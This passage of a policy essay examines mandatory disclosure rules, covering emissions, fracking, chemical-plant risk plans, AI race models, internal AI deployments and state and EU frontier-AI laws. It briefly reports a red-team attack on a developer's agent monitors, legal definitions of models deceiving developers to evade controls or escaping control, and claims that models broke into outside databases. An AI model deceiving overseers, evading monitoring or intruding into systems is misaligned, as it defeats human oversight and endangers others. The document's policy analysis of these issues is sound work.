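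Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Cuts were about five percentage points larger where a state's senators had supported climate bills, which suggests that firms made them partly to avoid stricter laws, a threat that disclosure itself did not create.

Canada is a reasonable but imperfect comparison. Its economy and energy markets move closely with those of the United States, but cheap shale gas was giving American factories a reason to burn less coal and oil. Tomar allowed for regional gas prices, though this may not capture everything. The sites also certify their own reports, and EPA had never punished anyone under the programme when Tomar wrote. As a check, Tomar estimated carbon dioxide emissions from the carbon monoxide that sites reported to a different EPA inventory and found a similar fall, which a firm could have produced only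 by falsifying both sets of figures.

The results for power plants, which Tomar left out, are less encouraging. The government already had emissions data for plants of every size, and the new programme made the larger plants' figures easier to find. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared plants above and below the reporting threshold between 2004 and 2018. Plants in the programme cut their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by 7% relative to exempt ones.

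But some owners had plants of both kinds, and emissions per unit of electricity rose by 25% to 56% at their exempt plants. Owners appear to have moved production to their smaller plants, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). In the published version of the study, Yang and colleagues report that the reduction no longer holds for firms as a whole.

Moving emissions in this way also distorts the 7% figure, because the exempt plants were supposed to show what would have happened without the programme, and the programme changed them too. Suppose a reporting plant's emission rate falls from 100 to 98 while an exempt plant's rises from 100 to 105. The gap between them is now 7, but the reporting plant has improved by only 2.

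Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues also found that, at the level of whole firms, those in the programme reduced their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) by more than other firms did, but did not reduce their total emissions by more. A growing company can become more efficient and still emit as much as before, and only its total emissions affect the atmosphere.

### Fracking

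Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. Much of the water returns to the surface full of salts, and it can reach streams through spills or careless disposal. From about 2010, many American states made operators disclose details of their drilling and the chemicals they used in each new well, according to IESE Business School.

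Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, looked for four salts that indicate pollution from fracking. States introduced their disclosure rules at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in streams where a rule was in effect with changes elsewhere. Concentrations of the salts fell by 9% to 14% after the rules began, without a significant drop in fracking.

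Bonetti and colleagues found that, after publication, the operators polluted less per unit of production, had fewer spills and made less use of hazardous chemicals. The improvement was greatest in places with strong local media and active protest groups. Publication gave these groups the location of each well and the name of its operator, which made it easier to connect a polluted stream with a particular company.

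The researchers measured the water itself, so, unlike in the early work on the Toxics Release Inventory, an operator could not improve the result by changing how it filled in a form. The study's weakness is that states chose when to adopt their rules. Many were revising other regulations on drilling and waste during the same boom, and a state under enough public pressure to require disclosure may also have inspected wells more carefully. Still, the rules had an effect even though operators could withhold some ingredients as trade secrets.

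### Do privately owned firms respond?

The evidence on ownership is thin and contradictory. The mine rule does not apply to owners outside the SEC's reporting system. Their mines improved less than the registered owners' mines, but this is weak evidence of what the unregistered owners would have done if they had also had to publish reports.

Yang and colleagues found that emission rates fell more at power plants owned by listed companies, where the cut was about 10%. That fits with pressure from shareholders. At other industrial sites, Tomar found larger cuts where the owner was not listed, but gave the result little weight because it could have several explanations. Perhaps listed companies had already made the easiest improvements, so private firms had more to learn from competitors' figures. The fracking rules applied to both listed and private operators, and the headline estimate combines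 them.

A private firm has no share price to fall, but it may still face local protests, worried lenders and the threat of a new law. Tomar's results suggest that it can also learn from its competitors. The lack of a share price is therefore not a good reason to exempt it from reporting harm to outsiders, particularly since some private firms cause a lot of harm. Gözlügöl and Ringe cite a 2017 report that linked 100 fossil fuel producers to 71% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988. Nine of the 100 were private companies.

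Several governments now require large private firms to report on climate. In 2022, Britain extended this requirement to private companies with more than 500 employees and more than £500 million in turnover. In 2023, California passed a law that covers public and private American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. Rouen and Cohen put the number affected at nearly 2,600.

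California's first reports were due on November 10, 2026, and the state must publish them within 90 days. They cover a company's direct emissions and those from the energy it buys. Nobody can yet know whether emissions will fall as a result. Companies have challenged the law in court, and a related law on climate-related financial risk is on hold while a court considers an appeal.

California requires companies to report their total emissions, while the federal programme requires them to report site by site. A power company could not improve its total just by moving production to a small plant. But the manager of a cement works would learn little from a competitor's total if it combined 30 factories in several industries. A law would need to require both figures to prevent companies from improving their numbers by moving production, without losing the benefit that Tomar found.

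The federal programme may not last. In September 2025 EPA proposed ending reporting for almost every type of site, though some businesses asked it to keep the programme. EPA has not made a final decision. The National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* reports that in October 2026 EPA postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions for a second time, to March 10, 2027. Environmental groups have sued over the delay. A repeal would allow researchers to see whether emissions rise again when publication stops.

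### Conflict minerals and forced labour

The Dodd-Frank Act also tried to use company reports to reduce violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups earned money from mines. Companies that report to the SEC must investigate whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbours. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* treats this rule and the mine safety rule as examples of the same approach and suggests that the approach is working, but its evidence comes from American mines.

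The record in Congo is much worse. In 2024 the GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the east of the country. The rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines, possibly because armed groups turned to gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals.

Half a dozen traders and manufacturers may stand between an electronics company and a mine, and a smelter can mix ore from many places. In the first reports, most companies said they could not determine where their minerals came from. A company could avoid the problem by not buying from the region, which might improve its report but leave honest miners without customers.

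Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 has a similar weakness. It requires businesses with turnover of at least £36 million, listed or private, to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing to prevent forced labour in their operations and supply chains. A business can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The law does not require any figures, so readers cannot easily compare one firm with another. A company that searches its suppliers thoroughly and reports the forced labour it finds may look worse than one that never searched.

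### Conditions for success

Publication works best when a figure improves only if the firm's conduct does. Inspectors can count unsafe practices in a mine, and chemists can measure salt in a stream, but forced labourers hidden behind several layers of suppliers are much harder to count. The figures also need to be comparable, because a manager can use a competitor's emissions figures only if both firms measure emissions in roughly the same way. Finally, the harm must be traceable to a particular firm. Otherwise each company can blame another, as buyers of mixed metals can.

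Someone must also be willing and able to put pressure on the firm, though it need not be the people harmed. Investors helped to make mines safer for workers, and local campaigners probably did more about fracking than investors did. But a private company with patient owners, no consumer brand and no active neighbours could publish embarrassing figures for years without losing anything.

Frequent harms are more likely to meet these conditions. If one mine has 20 injuries a year and a similar mine has 40, the difference soon becomes obvious. Accident records are less useful for comparing the risk of rare disasters. If one chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance, there is a roughly 90% chance that neither will have one in ten years. Their published accident records would be identical, although one plant is ten times as likely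 to have a catastrophic accident in any given year.

For such dangers, a disclosure law has to rely on signs that a disaster is becoming more likely, such as near misses or neglected precautions. Safety citations are one such sign, but they are useful only if breaking the rules makes accidents more likely, which researchers have disputed for some mining regulations. They also depend on regular checks by someone other than the firm. US inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write the citations themselves.

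## Should the information go to the public or only to a regulator?

Firms are often least willing to publish their near misses and neglected precautions, and some of this information would help someone who wanted to cause a disaster. Governments can avoid both problems by having firms report confidentially to a regulator, as hedge fund advisers do on Form PF, but fewer people can then act on the information.

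### What each choice gives up

Publication attracts readers the legislature may not have had in mind. Tomar found that managers at competing firms used the published greenhouse gas figures more than investors or customers did.

Publishing the information also exposes the regulator to scrutiny. If a chemical plant reports the same faulty valve three years in a row and no inspector comes, a local journalist can ask the agency why. The journalist wouldn't know about the valve if the reports were confidential.

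Competitors can read a published report too, and may learn a trade secret that cost millions to develop. They can also copy bad conduct as well as good, so a firm that learns that a rival has been skipping an expensive safety test may decide to skip it too.

Publishing information that suggests a firm is in trouble can sometimes cause the trouble. In 1932 the names of American banks that had borrowed from a government rescue agency became public. Other banks then avoided its loans, fearing that depositors would take borrowing as a sign of weakness and withdraw their money.

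Confidentiality encourages people to report more, and more honestly. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and publishes what happened. This works because other pilots rarely need to know who made an error to learn from it. Removing names would work less well for chemical plants, because the neighbours need to know which plant a report is about.

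### The worst case at a chemical plant

Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must send EPA a risk management plan. The plan covers the plant's recent accidents, its precautions and a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the plant generally has to assume that its largest tank empties within ten minutes in calm weather. It then estimates how far the gas could travel at dangerous concentrations and how many people live within that distance.

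Residents can use a plant's worst-case accident estimate to object to a bigger tank, and fire chiefs can use it to plan an evacuation. A terrorist could use it to choose a target, especially if a national database let them sort plants by the number of people in danger. The EPA had planned to put everything online but left out the worst-case estimates after the FBI objected. Anyone could still have requested the estimates under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them.

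In August 1999, about six weeks after the first plans were due, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which blocked freedom of information requests for the worst-case sections for one year, and permanently if the government adopted rules on access within that time. Before writing the rules, the government had to assess how much online publication would help terrorists and how much public access would encourage plants to prevent accidents.

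In a fact sheet on the new rules, EPA and the Department of Justice (2000) reported the government's conclusion that public access would give plants a reason to reduce the risk of accidents, but that an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases. One successful attack could do more harm than many accidents. The government had to weigh these forecasts without knowing how likely an attack was.

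Under the rules, anyone can read the worst-case sections on paper in federal reading rooms. The government planned at least 50 of these rooms. Visitors must show photo identification and may see the sections for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country. They can also see the sections for any plant that could affect the area where they live or work. They may take handwritten notes but may not make copies.

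People who don't want to visit a reading room can submit an address and learn whether it might lie in a plant's danger zone. The reply does not name the plant, but it lists the agencies that can. This gives residents the answer they most need without giving an attacker a list of targets, though a patient attacker could submit many addresses.

State and local officials can obtain the worst-case sections for official use. Approved researchers, including those from industry and campaign groups, can also obtain them but may not pass them on. An official or researcher who deliberately breaks the rules faces fines of up to $1 million a year in total, but not prison. Officials may tell residents what a plan contains, as long as they don't release the worst-case sections or EPA's database of them. A plant's owner may publish its own worst case.

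The ten-plant limit hardly affects someone worried about the plant down the road. But one visitor would need more than eight years to look up 1,000 plants, so the limit hinders a journalist looking for the most dangerous company as much as a terrorist looking for the deadliest target. The Act also stops officials and researchers from publishing national or statewide rankings of named plants by their worst cases. Campaigners had used similar rankings to pressure factories in the Toxics Release Inventory.

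Officials and campaigners are still arguing over access to other information about the plants. A 2024 rule will require plants, from May 2027, to give hazard information to members of the public who ask for it (Mondaq, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*). In February 2026 EPA proposed to cancel this duty. It would also remove the map from its online tool and let people search only by county or plant name (National Law Review, *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in August, when Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) appeared.

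The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in a comment to EPA that too much transparency can help terrorists and hostile states. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (2026) opposed the proposal and objected that EPA had already removed information people needed to comment on it.

Reportable accidents at these plants fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to EPA figures in Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. The limits on access to the worst-case scenarios applied throughout, so accidents can fall without wide publication. The figures aren't enough to tell whether accidents would have fallen faster with wide publication.

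### A race to build AI

Published information can be dangerous even when the competitors who use it mean no harm. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety effort s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

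Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability, c, minus its level of precaution, s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have randomly drawn capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with µ equal to 2 and e equal to 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the added danger. The more capable team wins and there is no disaster.

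If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety effort of c/(1 + e), which is half its capability here. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.6. The stronger team wins again, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team considers defeat as bad as disaster, so it has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which would give it a score of 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety effort to about 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

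This knowledge would have made the race safer if the teams had been further apart in capability. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.3, the stronger team could have taken every precaution and still won, with a score of 0.5. Without knowing how weak its rival was, it would have accepted an unnecessary 25% chance of disaster.

Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might give two teams, the formulas in the paper produce these probabilities of disaster:

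| What the teams know | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 10, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 1% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 10% | 42% |

In the middle column, skill matters much more than cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2, so a risk-taker wins only if both teams are below 2, which happens 4% of the time. When teams know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens 19% of the time. In the last column, the teams mind losing less, and it is safer for them to know both capabilities than only their own.

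Armstrong and colleagues stress that ignorance is always the safest condition in their model. This has little practical use for disclosure law, because no law can stop a developer from knowing how good its own systems are. The useful comparison is between the last two rows. If developers report confidentially to a regulator, rivals still know only their own capabilities, but if the information is published, they also learn each other's.

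### What if the leader can lose?

In this model, a team with even a slightly higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their version, a team whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 99% of the time if m is 50, 65% if m is 6 and 52% if m is 1.

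Luck can reverse the result. The paper's plotted example assumes high enmity and uses m for how strongly a lead improves the odds of winning. Publishing capabilities was more dangerous than keeping them private when m was above about 6, and safer when it was below. If a small lead barely improves the odds, even close rivals have little reason to sacrifice safety for one. Rivals who learn that they are far apart still have less reason to race.

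Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the Americans discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a public and genuine demonstration by a close rival, and it made the United States speed up its own satellite programme.

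These examples were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. The missile case also supports checking claims more than it supports publishing them, because the Soviet Union had been making false public claims all along.

A wide gap also does not always make a race less risky. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Stafford and others that a larger gap reduces the risk between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise concludes that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

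Nobody has measured how much a lead over competitors matters in AI development. A small lead may be worth little if competitors can match a new model within a few months, but it could grow quickly if AI begins to speed up its own development. Publishing information about a model's capabilities would then be more dangerous.

### Capabilities and precautions

Both models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities. Publishing precautions, by contrast, could help rivals agree to be careful. In the earlier example, the teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 could both promise complete safety. The stronger team would still win, and there would be no disaster.

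But the weaker team would be tempted to cheat, because by cutting its safety effort to just under 0.7 it could win and have almost a 70% chance of success, instead of losing and getting nothing. The agreement would hold only if someone could detect the cut and penalize it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy between teams can hinder such agreements.

Learning about a rival's precautions could also make a developer less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race lasting at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied.

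In the study's planned tests, neither raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they played unsafe. Further analysis suggested that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, or when they were behind.

These patterns need confirming, since the researchers looked for them only after the planned tests had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer could harm outsiders. The players in every pair could see each other's moves, so the experiment did not test secrecy. Still, the experiment suggests that publishing a careless firm's practices could make its rivals more careless, unless a regulator or customers penalise the firm.

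### AI models at work inside their developers

Developers increasingly use their own AI models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next models. Outsiders see little of this work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what developers should reveal about this work and to whom. The proposal also covers models available to the public, because a released model can still damage a developer's systems or sabotage its research.

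They would give the public a general account and reserve sensitive details for regulators and trusted outside reviewers:

| Subject | For the public | For regulators and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores and broad differences from released models | Exact amounts of computing power used internally |
| Use | The kinds of work the models do | Where they work in the training process and how independently |
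| Safeguards | How the developer trains models to behave well, and an outline of its monitoring | How particular monitors work and how testers got past them |
| Governance | How staff can raise concerns | Which staff have access, and details of audits |

Some information could go to regulators first and to the public later. For example, a developer could tell regulators at once how a new internal model relates to its existing ones, then tell the public after a short delay, when the news would be less useful to competitors. Charnock and colleagues want reports at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

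Regulators and outside reviewers have different strengths. A reviewer can both read about a safeguard and test it. David Rein, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing enough detail for anyone to try this would help attackers too. But a reviewer usually works at the developer's invitation and can't order it to fix anything. A regulator may have the power to order fixes but lack staff who can run the tests, so it would often need the reviewer's findings.

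Charnock and colleagues recognise that disclosure could encourage a race. If a developer announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore keep such figures confidential where publishing a general summary would not be safe enough. They consider the remaining danger minimal because regulators and reviewers would oversee developers better. This is optimistic, since better-informed overseers can slow a race only if they have some power over the developers.

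Rivals may learn about a developer's progress even if a regulator keeps its disclosures confidential, because developers like to advertise their progress. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that its Mythos Preview model made its staff four times as productive on average.

The case for confidentiality is stronger when the information concerns safeguards. A developer that had to publish every weakness it found in them might stop looking. Reporting in confidence avoids public embarrassment, though the developer may still worry about how the regulator will react.

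Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's report. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because California requires them to publish their approach to safety, creating a record that others can later hold against them. But a false statement harms a developer only if someone discovers that it is false. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, which is a much better check than a written report, though it depended on the companies' cooperation.

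Outsiders would still need a way to judge the regulator. The regulator could publish how many reports it received, what kinds of changes it asked for and how many developers made them, without revealing how any safeguard works. If it had received 40 reports and never asked for a change, a journalist could then at least ask why.

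## What must AI developers disclose, and what is each duty for?

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American law on the most capable AI models. It makes developers publish some information about the dangers of their models and send other, more sensitive information to state officials in confidence. New York and Illinois have copied most of it, and the European Union has broader rules.

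The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the leading AI developers had begun to publish safety plans voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. Legislators therefore wanted standard reports that would alert officials and the public to serious dangers.

### Who has to report, and about what

The duties apply to frontier developers, firms that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training, even if the firm started from an existing model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, because legislators did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. A firm's duties do not depend on whether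 its shares trade publicly or how many shareholders it has.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up over thousands of separate conversations.

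SB 53's definition of a catastrophe also excludes investors' losses, because the Act does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. If a developer collapsed and its shareholders lost $50 billion, that loss would not be a catastrophe under the Act, although it is the kind of loss that disclosure under securities law is meant to warn investors about.

### What developers publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for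 the change within 30 days.

Once a large developer publishes its framework, California's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. But the Act does not set a minimum level of safety. Suppose one developer promises 1,000 hours of outside testing for each model and carries out 900, while another promises "appropriate" testing and carries out 50. The more careful developer has broken the law and the other probably has not, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

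Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic details about the model: its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Disclosing the evaluators' role matters because people may take test results as an assurance of safety. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how long outside testers had with a model, how much access they got, and whether the developer paid them or limited what they could say.

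A developer may black out trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### What developers report in confidence

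All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The purpose is to let officials respond in time to help.

Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
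- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last of these can be a near miss. If a foreign spy copies a model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. This is a serious gap in a law about rare disasters, because near misses may be the only warning. Bommasani and colleagues, however, recommended starting with a narrow list because reporting systems in other fields had sometimes collected so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. Officials could widen the list as they learned more.

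Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they tell the Office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. This duty covers unreleased models, which the published reports do not cover. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

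California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports or the summaries, because legislators thought publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, the Office will produce an annual report that combines information about incidents and leaves out names.

Whistleblower protection helps officials learn what a developer has left out of its disclosures. It covers employees who work on these risks and have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the developer has broken the Act. The developer may not punish them for reporting this to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the firm with the power to investigate, or stop them from doing so. The Act does not list journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous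 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct, and Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might not be illegal. SB 53 largely closes this gap for large developers by making it a violation for them to break their own published frameworks. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

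The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. That is 0.2% of a year's sales for a firm with $500 million in revenue, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. If a report to the Office of Emergency Services describes a grave danger, the Act gives the office no power to make the developer address it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, and requires much the same framework and model reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

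The reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets this office write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could fill a gap without new legislation. Large developers pay the office's costs and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

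New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and anyone who did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. The law requires more of private firms, which usually disclose less, because federal securities law already makes large shareholders in listed companies identify themselves.

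Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is at risk. The main difference from the other states' laws, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits begin in 2028.

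The law firm Akerman had noted that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a wider move from self-reporting to independent verification. A compliance audit is still limited by the framework it checks, because the auditor can find that a developer did the 50 hours of testing it promised without asking whether 50 hours was enough. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

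### The European Union

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently from finance, where the term means the risk that one institution's failure spreads to others. Under the Act, it is a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that people build on the models.

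Some risks fit both meanings fairly well. If 5,000 businesses rely on one model and it fails, they all have a problem on the same day. But the EU's term also covers the risk that a model helps a terrorist make a weapon, even if no company fails and nobody misses a loan payment.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues list other criteria the Commission may use, including the amount of training data, results on capability tests and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models below the threshold that may pose systemic risk.

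Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The EU law therefore requires more than disclosure. A code of practice finalised in July 2025 sets out how to comply. Under the code, developers are expected to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to publish summaries where this would help to assess or reduce the risks. Incident reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the law.

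Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A firm with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) observes that the EU law largely leaves out tools that a developer builds purely for its own use. California does impose a duty for such tools.

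| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
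| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Commission may evaluate models |

### The White House accord

No U.S. federal law imposes similar duties. Instead, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

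The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. An auditor can warn a company's board about weak controls in private, so the public may learn nothing from an audit. The commitments could still work by making managers pay attention to those weaknesses, if the board heeds the warning.

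### Reports as evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 see disclosure largely as a way to find out what further rules are needed, and don't expect it to make AI safe by itself. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called the Act a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

The idea comes from the California policy report, whose slogan was "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to work out how to manage the dangers, but it also needs independent ways to check what they say. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger of trust alone with ExxonMobil. The company's own scientists modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company had a reason to play down their evidence and publicly called such projections uncertain.

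The report also argues that developers don't fully understand their own products. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to test AI models, far more than any developer employs, and they may notice problems that a developer's staff would miss. Many companies' terms of service forbid such testing, so the report recommends legal protection for people who do it in good faith. SB 53 protects employees but not these researchers.

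In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting this approach into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too soon may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, a disaster may come first. The reports that SB 53 requires are supposed to ease this dilemma by showing sooner which dangers are real.

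Suppose a safety rule would cost $3 billion a year. It would prevent an average of $10 billion of harm a year if a suspected danger is real, and none if it is not. Lawmakers think there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, so the rule's expected benefit is $2 billion a year. This is less than its cost, so they do not adopt it. Now suppose developers' reports would show whether the danger is real. Lawmakers would adopt the rule only if it was, for a net gain of $7 billion a year. With a 20% chance of this, the reports are worth an average of $1.4 billion a year.

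The reports are worth nothing in this example if lawmakers would ignore them. The need for evidence also doesn't always justify waiting. If lawmakers thought there was a 40% chance that the danger was real, the rule's expected benefit would be $4 billion a year, so they should adopt it at once and use the reports to decide whether to keep it.

The argument for reporting accidents is weakest for catastrophic risks. A regulator can learn from 200 minor accidents and write a better rule, but the first clear evidence of a catastrophic risk might be the catastrophe itself. Developers may also fail to report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low when reporting adverse reactions to vaccines is mandatory, even though the people reporting have much less to lose than an AI company.

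Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, and that models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They want California to get enough information about serious incidents, become better at evaluating models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Singer was also a lead writer of the California policy report, so they are not detached observers.

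### Regulate the firm or the model?

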